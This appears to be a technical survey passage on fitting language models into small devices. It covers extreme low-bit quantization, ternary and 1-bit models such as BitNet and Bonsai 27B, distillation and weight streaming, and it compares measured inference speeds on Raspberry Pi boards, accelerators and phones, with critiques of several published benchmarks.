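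Many 2-bit models fail because they repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. The original Qwen3 1.7B completed its reasoning in 99% of attempts on MATH-500, but rounded 2-bit versions did so in only about half. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) wrote software that detects these loops and uses 16-bit computation to break them. This raised the MATH-500 score of a 2-bit Qwen3 8B from 17.2% to 74.2%. The method is less useful on a phone, which has no room for a 16-bit copy of the model.

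A user who asks a 2-bit model a few trivia questions may wrongly conclude that compression has not harmed it. When Sukthanker and Cameron left out parts of their method, the average score on seven standard multiple-choice and word-prediction tests barely changed, but the MATH-500 score fell by 6 to 15 points.

### Weights with only three values, or two

Weights can be made smaller still by restricting them to two or three values. A ternary weight is −1, 0 or +1 times the scale of its group, and a binary or "1-bit" weight is −1 or +1 times the scale. A ternary weight carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information, and a binary weight carries 1 bit. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds 0.125 bits per weight, which brings the totals to about 1.71 and 1.125 bits. The arithmetic also becomes simpler, since the processor can add, subtract or skip each input instead of multiplying it.

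Ternary weights take less space than 2-bit weights and have only slightly more rounding error. For weights that follow a bell curve, Sukthanker and Cameron calculate that the squared rounding error is 4% of the weights' variance at 3 bits, 15% at 2 bits, 19% for ternary weights and 36% for binary weights. The 2-bit format adds only the value −2 to the ternary values −1, 0 and 1, so it helps only on the negative side. When their software divided a budget of 2 bits per weight among the layers of Qwen3 1.7B, it made 75% of the weights ternary and 19% 3-bit, and used the 2-bit format for only 6%.

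Simply rounding weights to such coarse values would ruin most models, so researchers first trained models with coarse weights from scratch. A Microsoft Research team introduced BitNet, which has binary weights, in October 2023. BitNet b1.58 followed in February 2024. It added zero as a third possible value and is named for the 1.58 bits of information in a three-valued weight. The team reported that it matched conventional models of the same design from about 3 billion weights upwards, given the same training data. In April 2025 Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which has 2 billion weights and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. It needs about 0.4 GB of memory, excluding its token tables. Each BitNet model needs its own full training run, so the method cannot shrink existing models.

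### Bonsai 27B

PrismML instead starts from a finished model. In July 2026 it released two compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits and 17.6 GB in an ordinary 4-bit format. The ternary version should take 5.9 GB, but according to PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf* model card, today's software stores each ternary weight in 2 bits, so in practice the model takes 7.2 GB and needs a laptop. The 1-bit version takes 3.9 GB. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) calls it the first model of its class to run on a phone, and says an app on an iPhone with 12 GB of memory can use only about 6 GB.

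| Tests (PrismML's results) | 16-bit original | Ternary | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Tool calling | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| **Average of all 15 tests** | **85.0** | **80.5** | **76.1** |

The overall result is impressive for a model that has lost 93% of its size. An ordinary "2-bit" file of the same model scored 72.7 at 9.4 GB. But the losses are uneven. Tool calling drops 6 points in the ternary version and 14 in the 1-bit version for phones, which fails 34% of these tasks, compared with 20% for the original. PrismML writes that tool calling stays "within a few points" of the original, which is a stretch for the ternary version and does not fit the 1-bit version. PrismML promotes the model mainly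 for agents, which depend on tool calling.

These scores all come from PrismML itself, as Notebookcheck points out. The closest outside evidence comes from Sukthanker and Cameron, who tested the company's smaller models alongside their own. On MATH-500, the original Qwen3 8B scored 96.9, the ternary Bonsai 8B 83.7 and the 1-bit version 71.8. On AIME, the original scored 71.2, the ternary version 24.4 and the 1-bit version 12.6. The 1-bit version lost much less on coding. It scored 61.0 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 63.4 for the original and 47.0 for Sukthanker and Cameron's own compressed model.

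The 8B models lost most in mathematics, while PrismML reports that the 27B model lost least in that subject. Both findings could be right, since larger models generally lose less and the newer release may use a better method. Sukthanker and Cameron are also promoting a rival method, and they count unfinished reasoning as wrong. Still, their results are a good reason to wait for independent tests of the 27B model before relying on its mathematics scores.

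The 1-bit version generates about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, according to PrismML's white paper, as reported in The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*. This is twice reading speed, but PrismML's scores come from a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. In tests by Lian and colleagues, a Qwen3 model of similar size wrote about 900 tokens of reasoning for a school mathematics problem and 18,600 for an AIME problem. If Bonsai wrote as much, the user would wait about 80 seconds for an answer to the school problem and 28 minutes for the AIME problem. The phone generates 672 tokens per percentage point of battery, according to the white paper, so the AIME problem would also use over a quarter of a full charge.

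Memory is tight too. PrismML says the model needs about 1.3 GB of working space on top of the weights. If the iPhone version needs the same, about 0.8 GB of the 6 GB remains for the KV cache. PrismML's measurements of the ternary version suggest that this would hold about 12,000 tokens, or four times as many if the runtime compresses the cache to 4 bits. The model's advertised context window is 262,000 tokens. Images need more memory. The version for Apple devices takes up 5.1 GB with its vision component, according to *Bonsai-27B-mlx-1bit, vision tower at 4-bit* by the Hugging Face user zk0hf, who made a 4.7 GB package.

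PrismML's model card compares Bonsai only with other 27B and 31B models. Phone owners would learn more from a comparison with a model that has fewer parameters but takes up the same 4 GB at 4 bits per weight.

### Training a small model on a large one's output

Instead of compressing the weights of a large model, a developer can train a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. This is known as distillation. In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct next token at each position. A teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 5% and "bicycle" practically nothing, so the student also learns which mistakes are reasonable. Training reduces the difference between the teacher's probabilities *p* and the student's probabilities *q*, usually measured as the Kullback–Leibler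 divergence:

**difference = sum over all tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)**

In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Meta used distillation in making Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. It removed parts of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the resulting models on the output probabilities of the 8B and 70B models. A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on its written answers instead. DeepSeek did this with R1-Qwen-1.5B, which learned from worked solutions by the company's R1 model, which is more than 400 times larger.

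Distillation can also repair a quantized model, with the 16-bit original as the teacher. Sukthanker and Cameron kept the rounded integers of Qwen3 1.7B fixed and adjusted only the scales and a few other values, less than 1% of the model, to match the original's probabilities. This alone raised its score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 14.8 to 47.5. Longer training, on data that included complete worked solutions, raised the score of a version of the same size from 46.7 to 73.0. At 8B, however, such training lowered the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 53.0 to 47.0.

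For a given amount of memory, a developer has to choose between more weights and more bits per weight. Among very small models, more bits can give better results. Sukthanker and Cameron found that an 8-bit Qwen3 0.6B (0.64 GB) scored 76.0 on MATH-500, slightly more than their 2-bit 1.7B model (0.52 GB). But their 2-bit 8B model (2.08 GB) scored 92.2, slightly more than the uncompressed 1.7B model (3.44 GB), which scored 91.2. For someone who simply downloads a model, the safest choice is usually the largest one that fits at about 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes sense mainly for large models whose developers trained them for it.

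### Leaving weights in storage

Some weights don't need to be in memory. Every language model has an embedding table, which contains a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the model looks up only the rows it needs. Google's Gemma 4 E2B also has embedding tables for each of its 35 layers, which let it store more information about each token with very little extra arithmetic. The "E" stands for "effective", because the model has 5.1 billion weights but only 2.3 billion without the embeddings.

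Because each token needs only a few kilobytes from these tables, they can stay in storage. Even if the device fetched a separate 4 KB block for every layer, it would read only 0.14 MB per token. The RK3588 board from *Budgeting Bytes* could read this in about 3 milliseconds, even at its slow rate for small scattered reads. By comparison, a Raspberry Pi 5 takes over 100 milliseconds to decode each token with this model, at about 9 tokens per second.

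The runtime has to support this. Raspberry Pi published results for two runtimes on the same board. With Google's LiteRT-LM, the model file was 2.5 GB but memory use peaked at 1.4 GB. With llama.cpp, the file was 2.7 GB and memory use reached 4.4 GB, which rules out a 4 GB board.

Ordinary weights are much harder to stream from storage, because the model needs nearly all of them for every token. Suppose a phone keeps 5 GB of the 17.6 GB version of Qwen3.6 27B in memory and reads the other 12.6 GB from storage for each token. The fastest current phone storage reads about 4 GB/s, so each token would take over 3 seconds and a 150-word answer more than 10 minutes. On the RK3588 board, which reads at 277 MB/s, the same answer would take two and a half hours. The 1-bit Bonsai, which fits in memory, needs about 18 seconds on an iPhone. Streaming slows prefill less, because one pass through the weights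 processes the entire prompt.

Streaming becomes practical when the software can predict which weights it will need. Apple's *LLM in a flash* (2023) showed this with models in which most intermediate values are zero for any given token. Weights that multiply a zero have no effect, so the software loaded only those likely to matter and kept recently used ones in memory. It ran models up to twice the size of the available memory, and on the main processor it was four to five times as fast as simple streaming. This is harder with many newer models, which produce far fewer zeros. Apple's 20B on-device model doesn't depend on zeros, because its design limits each request to a small part of the weights.

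## How fast do models run on single-board computers?

A Raspberry Pi 5 generates about 11 tokens per second with a typical 1B model, which is twice reading speed, and about 5 with a 3B model, which is close to reading speed. Older Raspberry Pis are slower, and boards with faster memory are quicker. However, published speeds for the same model on the same board can differ by a factor of more than 30, and not all of them are credible.

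### Speed by model size

Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers*, tested 25 open-weight models with 135 million to 7 billion weights. They used a Raspberry Pi 4 with 4 GB of memory, a Raspberry Pi 5 with 8 GB and an Orange Pi 5 Pro, a competing board with an eight-core processor. They ran all the models with Ollama in the Q4_K_M format, using one-sentence prompts such as a request for a five-paragraph paper on American history. Eighteen of the models ran on all three boards.

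On the Raspberry Pi 4, only the 135M models decoded at more than 15 tokens per second, and models with a billion weights or more typically stayed below 5. On the Pi 5, the smallest models exceeded 20 tokens per second, models of up to 1.5B ran at 5 to 15, and 3B models ran at 2 to 5. The Orange Pi also ran 1B to 1.5B models at 5 to 15 tokens per second, and could also run 3B to 7B models at 1.5 to 5. Power use peaked at 8 W on the Pi 4, 10 W on the Pi 5 and 14 W on the Orange Pi, with no screen or other devices attached. Power use depended more on the number of busy processor cores than on model size.

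*Research and analysis of performance of LLM on the Raspberry Pi 5*, from the network-security project Stratosphere Linux IPS, reports speeds for eight models. With Ollama and Q4_K_M quantization, Gemma 3 1B decoded at 11.5 tokens per second, Llama 3.2 1B at 11.2, Qwen2.5 1.5B at 10.0, Qwen2.5 3B at 5.2 and Llama 3.2 3B at 4.7. The Llama 3.2 3B result is close to the 4.5 to 4.6 that another user measured on the Compute Module 5. BitNet b1.58 2B4T, whose weights take only three values, reached 8.1 in its own runtime, compared with 5.8 for Granite 3.1 2B, an ordinary model of similar size.

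Multiplying each speed by the model's file size shows that the board read all eight models at roughly 9 to 10 GB/s, as the Compute Module did. For short conversations on a Pi 5, the decode speed in tokens per second is therefore roughly **9.5 divided by the file size in gigabytes**. The tested models are mostly from 2023 and 2024, but the rule should work for newer ones too, because it depends on file size, not model quality.

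The rule underestimates the speed of models that read only part of the file for each token. Geerling (2026), in *Raspberry Pi's new AI HAT adds 8GB of RAM for local LLMs*, ran Qwen3 30B on a Pi 5 with 16 GB of memory, using a version that the developer ByteShape compressed to about 10 GB. The model is a mixture-of-experts with about 3 billion active parameters, so the board reads only around 1 GB per token. In principle, the model can decode about as fast as an ordinary 1.5B model. Geerling called it "not a speed demon", but it wrote a working to-do list app.

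Memory use is harder to predict from file size. In Stratosphere's tests, Qwen2.5 1.5B and SmolLM2 1.7B both had files of about 1 GB, but Qwen used 1.8 GB of memory and SmolLM2 used 5.3 GB. Most of the difference is probably the KV cache, which is smaller in Qwen because it uses grouped-query attention.

Long prompts are a bigger problem than slow decoding. Stratosphere also asked the models to classify network logs, with a prompt of about 5,000 tokens. All the 3B models failed because the test program closed the connection before they finished. Stratosphere estimates that an answer would have taken about 15 minutes. Users also have to increase Ollama's context window for such a prompt, because the default on the Pi is 4,096 tokens, whatever the model supports.

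### Why fewer cores can be faster

Nguyen and Nguyen also tested Llamafile, a runtime that packs a model and the program that runs it into a single file. They report that, across four models on the Orange Pi, it decoded three to four times as fast as Ollama and used 30 to 40% less power. TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, reached 27.5 tokens per second. Compatibility problems kept the Raspberry Pis out of the comparison, but the paper's conclusion repeats the speed gain without limiting it to the Orange Pi.

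A Pi 5 could not gain nearly as much. At 27.5 tokens per second, the Orange Pi was reading about 19 GB/s, more than the theoretical maximum of the Pi 5's memory. The Pi 5 already reads 9 to 10 GB/s with Ollama and reached only about 12 GB/s in a memory test. Even a perfect runtime would therefore be only about a quarter faster, which fits Stratosphere's finding that llama.cpp was 10 to 20% faster than Ollama.

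The power saving may come mostly from using fewer cores rather than from Llamafile itself. Llamafile ran best on four cores, and the Orange Pi's power use peaked at 9 W with four active cores, 36% less than the 14 W peak with eight.

The Orange Pi has four fast cores and four slow ones. When all eight share a layer, the fast cores have to wait for the slow ones before the next layer can begin. Turing Pi used llama.cpp to test its RK1, a small computer whose RK3588 chip has the same arrangement. Liquid AI's LFM2.5 2.6B decoded at about 14 tokens per second with four threads (parallel strands of work, usually one per core) and 9 with eight.

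Ollama, by contrast, became faster with every core added in Nguyen and Nguyen's tests. Owners of such boards therefore need to try several settings. The Pi 5's four cores are identical, so using all of them makes sense unless other programs need the processor.

### Two sets of results for Gemma 4

In August 2026 Raspberry Pi and Google published speeds for Gemma 4 E2B on an 8 GB Pi 5. The test used a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token answer. With Google's runtime, LiteRT-LM, the board processed the prompt (prefill) at **99 tokens per second** and generated the answer (decode) at **9 tokens per second**, using 1.4 GB of memory. A user would wait about 10 seconds for the first word and another 28 seconds for the rest of the answer.

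Other sources give similar decode speeds. Google's documentation, by McCullough, lists 133 tokens per second for prefill and 8 for decode on a 16 GB Pi 5. Rovai's *LiteRT-LM* gives an expected decode speed of 4 to 8 tokens per second.

The comparison with llama.cpp is less reliable because Raspberry Pi's post gives two different sets of speeds for llama.cpp and doesn't explain the difference. The main table lists 24 tokens per second in prefill and 4 in decode, but the appendix lists 58 and 7. LiteRT-LM is about four times as fast in prefill and twice as fast in decode using the table's figures, but only 1.7 and 1.3 times as fast using the appendix's.

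The appendix figures are more plausible. Without its embedding tables, the model has 2.3 billion weights, which take up about 1.3 GB at 4.5 bits each. Generating 7 tokens per second would mean reading about 9 GB/s, which matches the Pi's rate with other models, while 4 tokens per second would mean reading only about 5 GB/s. A reader commented under the post that llama.cpp was much faster on their Pi 5, but gave no figures.

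The appendix may mix two test runs. It also lists output speeds of 27.3 characters per second for LiteRT-LM and 12.8 for llama.cpp. The ratio between these speeds fits decode speeds of 9 and 4 tokens per second far better than 9 and 7.

LiteRT-LM is not always faster than llama.cpp. With the much smaller Gemma 3 270M, llama.cpp reached 462 tokens per second in prefill and 39 in decode, compared with 433 and 23 for LiteRT-LM. For Gemma 4 E2B on a Pi, LiteRT-LM's clearest advantage is that it needs 3 GB less memory.

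A runtime can also be a poor match for the processor. *First Gemma 4 ExecuTorch Deployment on Raspberry Pi 5* describes how a developer got the same model to work on a Pi 5 with ExecuTorch, but it ran many times slower than with llama.cpp. The chip designer Arm had reported large speed gains for Gemma 4 with some of the same software, but on newer phone chips, which have special instructions for matrix arithmetic that the Pi 5 lacks.

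### A result that is thirty times too slow

*Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.3 tokens per second for Qwen2.5 1.5B on an 8 GB Pi 5. Stratosphere measured 10 tokens per second with the same runtime and format. At 0.3 tokens per second, a 150-word answer would take 11 minutes.

The way Renney and colleagues calculate speed explains very little of this. They divide the number of tokens by the total time, including the wait for the first token. At 0.3 tokens per second, their 100-token answers took about 330 seconds, including a 26-second wait. Excluding the wait raises the speed only to 0.33 tokens per second. (Their table labels the waits as milliseconds, but the values only make sense as seconds.)

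Llama 3.2 1B ran at 0.39 tokens per second and the 3B version at 0.14, both roughly thirty times slower than in Stratosphere's tests. A fixed delay per token would have slowed the smaller model more, and a lack of memory would have slowed the larger one more, so neither is a likely cause. Prefill was also slow. The first token took 26 seconds with an 11-word prompt, whereas in a test by Hailo, a Pi 5 needed 2 seconds for a 96-token prompt with a model of the same size.

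The board drew about 11 W, roughly what a Pi 5 uses under full load, so the processor was probably busy rather than waiting for storage or slowing down to avoid overheating. The paper gives no cause, but Ollama may have been doing the arithmetic very inefficiently on this board, or another program may have been competing for the processor.

This error undermines one of the paper's main conclusions, that accelerators can be up to 40 times as energy-efficient as the processor alone. Most of that advantage disappears at the speeds others have measured on the Pi 5.

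### How test conditions change the result

Correct measurements can differ widely depending on whether they include the wait for the first token, as those of Renney and colleagues do. In Raspberry Pi's test, Gemma 4 E2B in LiteRT-LM produces 9 tokens per second without that wait and 6.6 with it. The gap would be larger with a longer prompt or a shorter answer.

Most tests also start with an empty conversation. *Taking a look at Gemma 4 E2B (QAT)* (pt13762104, 2026) tested the model in llama.cpp with and without 4,096 tokens of earlier text. On one processor, the earlier text reduced prefill from 81 to 43 tokens per second and decode from 15.1 to 12.7.

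Some papers define "throughput" differently. *Characterizing and Understanding Energy Footprint and Efficiency of Small Language Model* (Islam, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the Pi 5 with two Nvidia Jetson boards, but it measures throughput as the number of multiple-choice questions answered per second. Its figures show which board finished the test sooner, but not how fast it generated text.

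The table shows speeds in tokens per second for single-board computers and accelerators. Speeds marked "overall" include the wait for the first token.

| Device | Model | Format | Runtime | Prompt | Prefill | Decode | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 1B and larger | Q4_K_M | Ollama | One sentence | – | Usually under 5 | Nguyen and Nguyen |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Q4_K_M | Ollama | Short | – | 10.0 | Stratosphere Linux IPS |
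| Raspberry Pi 5 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Q4_K_M | Ollama | 11 words | – | 0.3 overall (implausible) | Renney and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Llama 3.2 3B | Q4_K_M | Ollama | Short | – | 4.7 | Stratosphere Linux IPS |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Gemma 4 E2B | Quantization-aware training | LiteRT-LM | 1,024 tokens | 99 | 9 | Raspberry Pi |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Gemma 4 E2B | Q4_0 | llama.cpp | 1,024 tokens | 24 or 58 | 4 or 7 | Raspberry Pi |
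| Orange Pi 5 Pro | TinyLlama 1.1B | Q4_K_M | Llamafile, 4 cores | One sentence | – | 27.5 | Nguyen and Nguyen |
| Turing Pi RK1 | LFM2.5 2.6B | Q4_K_M | llama.cpp, 4 threads | Short | 30 | 14 | Turing Pi |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4-bit | Hailo-Ollama | 258 tokens | About 200 | 6.9 | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super (GPU) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Q4_K_M | Ollama | 11 words | – | 9.1 overall | Renney and colleagues |
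| M5Stack LLM module | Qwen2.5 1.5B | – | StackFlow | 11 words | – | 2.6 overall | Renney and colleagues |

### Add-on accelerators

The Raspberry Pi AI HAT+ 2 adds a Hailo-10H chip with 8 GB of its own memory to a Pi 5. When the chip launched, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported more than 10 tokens per second for 2B models. Measured speeds are lower, even with a smaller model. Tummalapalli and colleagues got 6.9 tokens per second with Qwen2.5 1.5B, and Hailo's *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct* page lists 7.35.

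In July 2025 Hailo listed 8.0 tokens per second for the same model, but quantization had reduced that version's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59 to 51. The current version rounds the weights in smaller groups, which should reduce the loss of accuracy.

The Pi's processor usually generates answers faster than the Hailo-10H. Geerling ran every model that Hailo offered in January 2026 on both chips, and the Hailo-10H came close to the Pi's processor only with Qwen2.5 Coder 1.5B. Geerling attributes the gap to power, since the Hailo-10H can use at most 3 W and the Pi's processor 10 W. File size may also matter. Both chips use the same type of memory, but Hailo's version of Qwen2.5 1.5B is 1.64 GB, while the Q4_K_M version is just under 1 GB, so the Hailo-10H may have to read more data for each token.

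The accelerator is strongest at prefill. In a post for Raspberry Pi, Hailo reports that the first token after a 96-token prompt took 0.32 seconds on the Hailo-10H and 2.04 seconds on the Pi's processor with llama.cpp. Hailo recommends the board for tasks with long inputs and short outputs, such as describing camera images or turning speech into commands.

These figures and the decode speeds above suggest that the accelerator finishes first when the prompt is at least two and a half to three times as long as the answer. With a 500-token prompt of sensor data and a 20-token command in reply, the accelerator takes about 5 seconds and the Pi's processor about 13. With a 50-token question and a 200-token answer, the accelerator takes about 29 seconds and the processor about 21.

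Better software for the Pi's processor would narrow the accelerator's lead in prefill. LiteRT-LM reached 99 tokens per second on that processor with Gemma 4 E2B, while Hailo's comparison implies only 47 for llama.cpp with the smaller Qwen model. But an accelerator also leaves the Pi's processor and memory free for other programs.

The Hailo-10H also runs at a consistent speed. In 19 consecutive runs by Tummalapalli and colleagues, it took 81.5 to 81.6 seconds to write the same 564-token answer and never slowed down because of heat. Its speed varied much more between models when Renney and colleagues tested it, from 6.3 tokens per second overall with Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct to only 1.5 with DeepSeek's R1-Qwen-1.5B. These two models have nearly the same architecture, so the researchers' suggestion that the chip may be sensitive to architecture does not easily explain the difference.

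The average power of 1.87 W that Tummalapalli and colleagues report for the Pi and accelerator together is probably too low, because they list the idle power of the same combination as about 3.5 W. Their sensor measured the Pi's internal supply lines, and they note that the accelerator's own supply had no dedicated sensor, so the reading probably misses much of the total. Renney and colleagues measured about 6 W with a power meter. If that is right, the energy per token is about three times what Tummalapalli and colleagues report.

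Nvidia's **Jetson Orin Nano Super** has a memory bandwidth of 102 GB/s, six times that of the Pi 5, and its GPU shares this memory with the main processor. Bi and colleagues measured a decode speed of 25 tokens per second with Qwen2.5 1.5B at 8 bits per weight. Renney and colleagues got only 9.1 with a 4-bit version, which should be faster, while the board drew 12 to 13 W.

Their results also vary surprisingly little with model size. The Jetson's GPU ran Llama 3.2 3B at 6.3 tokens per second and Qwen2.5 0.5B at 13.3, although the Llama model has about six times as many weights. The 0.5B model was almost as fast on the Jetson's main processor, at 13.0. Something other than reading the weights probably took up much of the time, perhaps the software that starts each step or passes on each token. The Jetson's hardware can run models considerably faster than this.

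### Desktop graphics cards on a Raspberry Pi

A Raspberry Pi can run a 70B model at twice reading speed if attached graphics cards do the computation. *Big GPUs don't need big PCs* (Geerling, 2025) describes a GitHub user's setup with four Nvidia RTX A5000 cards attached to a Pi 5. Llama 3 70B generated 11.83 tokens per second on it, compared with 12 on an Intel server with the same cards.

The cards hold the weights in their own fast memory and do nearly all the arithmetic. The Pi mainly loads the model, starts each step and handles the text. The Pi's connection to the cards carries only about 850 MB/s, but very little data has to cross it for each token. The four cards could probably also exchange data through an external switch without going through the Pi.

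The slow connection matters more while the model loads. Geerling's USB drive delivered about 300 MB/s, so an 18 GB model would take about a minute to load. After that, the Pi can run most models about as fast as a desktop PC. With an RTX 4090, Qwen3 30B was less than 5% slower on the Pi than on the PC. With an older RTX 3060, the Pi was even slightly faster on Llama 2 13B.

TinyLlama was much slower on the Pi with the RTX 4090, probably because of the start-up delays that Chen found on data-centre GPUs. These delays matter most when the GPU is fast, the model is tiny and the main processor is slow.

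When Geerling used two different Nvidia cards, the data between them had to pass through the Pi, and the pair was slower than one card alone, though it could hold larger models. AMD's Radeon AI Pro R9700 was far slower on the Pi than on the PC, possibly because of its drivers. The Pi's main benefit is that it uses less power between questions. Without a graphics card, it used 4 to 5 W when idle, while the PC used 30 W.

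### The smallest devices

M5Stack's LLM module is 54 mm square and 13 mm thick, has an NPU rated at 3.2 TOPS, and draws about 1.4 W. In Renney and colleagues' tests, it ran Llama 3.2 1B at 3.4 tokens per second and Qwen2.5 1.5B at 2.6. These speeds include a wait of about 2 seconds for the first token. A tutorial for the device, *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct*, lists 3.6 tokens per second for the Qwen model, which is slower than most people read but about as fast as they speak.

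The basic version of that model has a context window of only 128 tokens, or just under 100 words, which is enough for a spoken command or a short question but not for a longer email.

Microcontrollers have too little memory for any of the models above. The module's 4 GB is thousands of times what most microcontrollers have, and even the 135M models in Nguyen and Nguyen's tests take up at least 80 MB in Q4_K_M.

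## How fast do models run on phones, and for how long?

A current flagship phone can run a small model several times as fast as a Raspberry Pi 5, but not for long. Recent iPhones running models of about 2 billion weights on their GPUs initially decode 40 to 56 tokens per second, but they lose roughly half that speed within minutes as they heat up. Mid-range phones are much slower from the start, and few people have tested them.

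### One answer on an iPhone 17 Pro

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports how long an iPhone 17 Pro takes to process a prompt of 1,024 tokens (about 770 words) and write an answer of 256 tokens (about 190 words). Artificial Analysis benchmarks AI models, and its partner Liquid AI, a developer of small models, measured the speeds in August 2026. All the models ran in llama.cpp on the phone's GPU, in 4-bit or smaller formats. To qualify, a model had to fit into 8 GB of memory together with the KV cache for about 8,000 tokens. Of the 41 model files in the benchmark, 33 ran on the phone.

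| Model | Weights | Time for prompt and answer | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 0.23B | 0.9 s | about 0.4 GB |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8.5B, of which 1.5B active | 5.7 s | 5.7 GB (on a Galaxy S26 Ultra) |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6B | 8.0 s | 2.3 GB |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3B | 21.4 s | 4.0 GB |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9B | over 25 s | 6.9 GB |

The slowest model, Falcon-H1R-7B, needed 26.7 seconds, about 30 times as long as the fastest.

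LFM2.5-8B-A1B finished more than four times as fast as the 9B model because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Its 1.5 billion active weights take up about 0.84 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, and the phone has to read only these for each token of the answer. For an ordinary model of the same size, it would have to read 4.8 GB. Prefill is faster too, because the amount of arithmetic also depends on the active weights. Ling 3.0 Tiny, which has a similar design, also took 5.7 seconds.

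Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette*, which presents the test software, reports that LFM2.5-8B-A1B also decoded 2.4 times as fast as the dense Qwen3.5 4B on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra. The phone still has to hold all of LFM2.5-8B-A1B's experts in memory.

Among ordinary models, the number of weights does not reliably predict speed. Nanbeige4.2-3B is only slightly larger than LFM2.5-2.6B but took almost three times as long, at 21 seconds. It decodes at 14 tokens per second, so generating the answer took about 18 of those seconds.

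A longer prompt adds little time on this phone. MiniCPM5-1B took 2.9 seconds to process the 1,024-token prompt and generate a 256-token answer, and Liquid AI lists 3.5 seconds with a prompt twice as long. The extra 1,024 tokens therefore added about 0.6 seconds, while generating the answer took more than 2 seconds.

But long prompts can slow decode considerably. On the Galaxy S26 Ultra, Granite 4.0 350M lost two thirds of its decode speed when the prompt grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens. Granite 4.0 H 350M lost only about a fifth, because most of its layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing KV cache.

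These times are close to the best the phones can do. Liquid AI clamped a powered cooler to the back of each phone, kept the phone on a charger, and waited before each timed run until the iPhone's chip was below 36 °C. If a phone took more than five minutes to cool, the software abandoned the test and recorded an error. Such errors are more likely with heavier models. Even with the cooler, the hottest part of the Galaxy S26 Ultra's processor reaches its limit of 105 °C within 2 to 4 seconds under full load.

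Liquid AI also has an interest in the results. It makes three of the six models that no other model beat on both speed and quality. Artificial Analysis reviewed the speed tests and ran the quality tests itself, and anyone can repeat the measurements with the open-source software.

### Other phones

The only other phone in Liquid AI's *On-device model benchmark leaderboard* is the Galaxy S26 Ultra, also a flagship. The two phones' results don't show which has the better chip. According to Liquid AI's *Limitations and Future Directions*, the iPhone tests use the GPU, but the Android tests use only the CPU because no way of using the GPU was consistently faster across all the models.

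In *I Tested On-Device AI on Android and iPhone*, Beebom journalist Arjun Sha compared four flagship phones using the same app, Google's AI Edge Gallery. Each phone ran Gemma 4 E2B with 256 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

| Phone | Chip | Processor used | Wait for first token | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone Air | Apple A19 Pro | GPU | 0.10 s | 51.3 tokens/s |
| iPhone Air | Apple A19 Pro | CPU | 0.38 s | 37.0 tokens/s |
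| Galaxy S26 Ultra | Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | GPU | 0.13 s | 48.6 tokens/s |
| Vivo X300 Pro | Dimensity 9500 | GPU | 0.29 s | 16.5 tokens/s |
| Pixel 10 Pro Fold | Tensor G5 | CPU | 1.65 s | 10.4 tokens/s |

The Pixel was barely faster than a Raspberry Pi 5, which decodes 9 tokens per second with the same model and runtime. The app offered only the CPU on the Pixel but used the GPU on the other Android phones, although Sha calls the results directly comparable. When both ran on the CPU, the iPhone was three and a half times as fast as the Pixel, not five times. The test may also understate the Pixel's speed, since Google released a version of the model for the Pixel's AI processor in July 2026.

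Mid-range phones are far slower than flagships. *From Data to Device* (2026) presents ELMOD, a 2.7B model trained mainly for German, and compares its speed on several phone chips. Running on the CPU at 8 bits per weight, ELMOD generates 21.0 tokens per second on the Snapdragon 8 Elite, a flagship chip from 2024, and 4.4 on the mid-range Snapdragon 7s Gen 3, which is just below reading speed.

At 8 bits, the model is about 2.7 GB, so the flagship was reading about 57 GB/s and the mid-range chip about 12 GB/s. Cai, Tian and colleagues (*Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, 2026) measured 57 to 60 GB/s on a phone with the same flagship chip, so ELMOD ran almost as fast as that phone's memory allows. A 4-bit version would read about half as much data per token and might reach 8 tokens per second on the mid-range chip.

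Limited memory can rule out cheaper phones. Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, tested eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights on a Galaxy S25 Ultra. They chose this phone partly because the models had not run reliably on mid-range and low-end devices, which had too little memory and overheated.

All eight models ran on the S25 Ultra's CPU. Ehsani and colleagues consider models of up to about 3B fast enough for conversation but call the 8B and 9B models unusable for it because they took well over 10 seconds to produce 100 tokens. This seems too strict, because the user can start reading before the answer is complete. At 100 tokens in 15 seconds, for example, the text would still arrive slightly faster than most people read.

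Older flagship phones can still run very small models well. *Less Is More* (2026) describes developing a game-like app feature that generates hints on the phone. A Pixel 7 Pro from 2022 needed 1 to 2 seconds for a hint of about 50 tokens, or 25 to 50 tokens per second.

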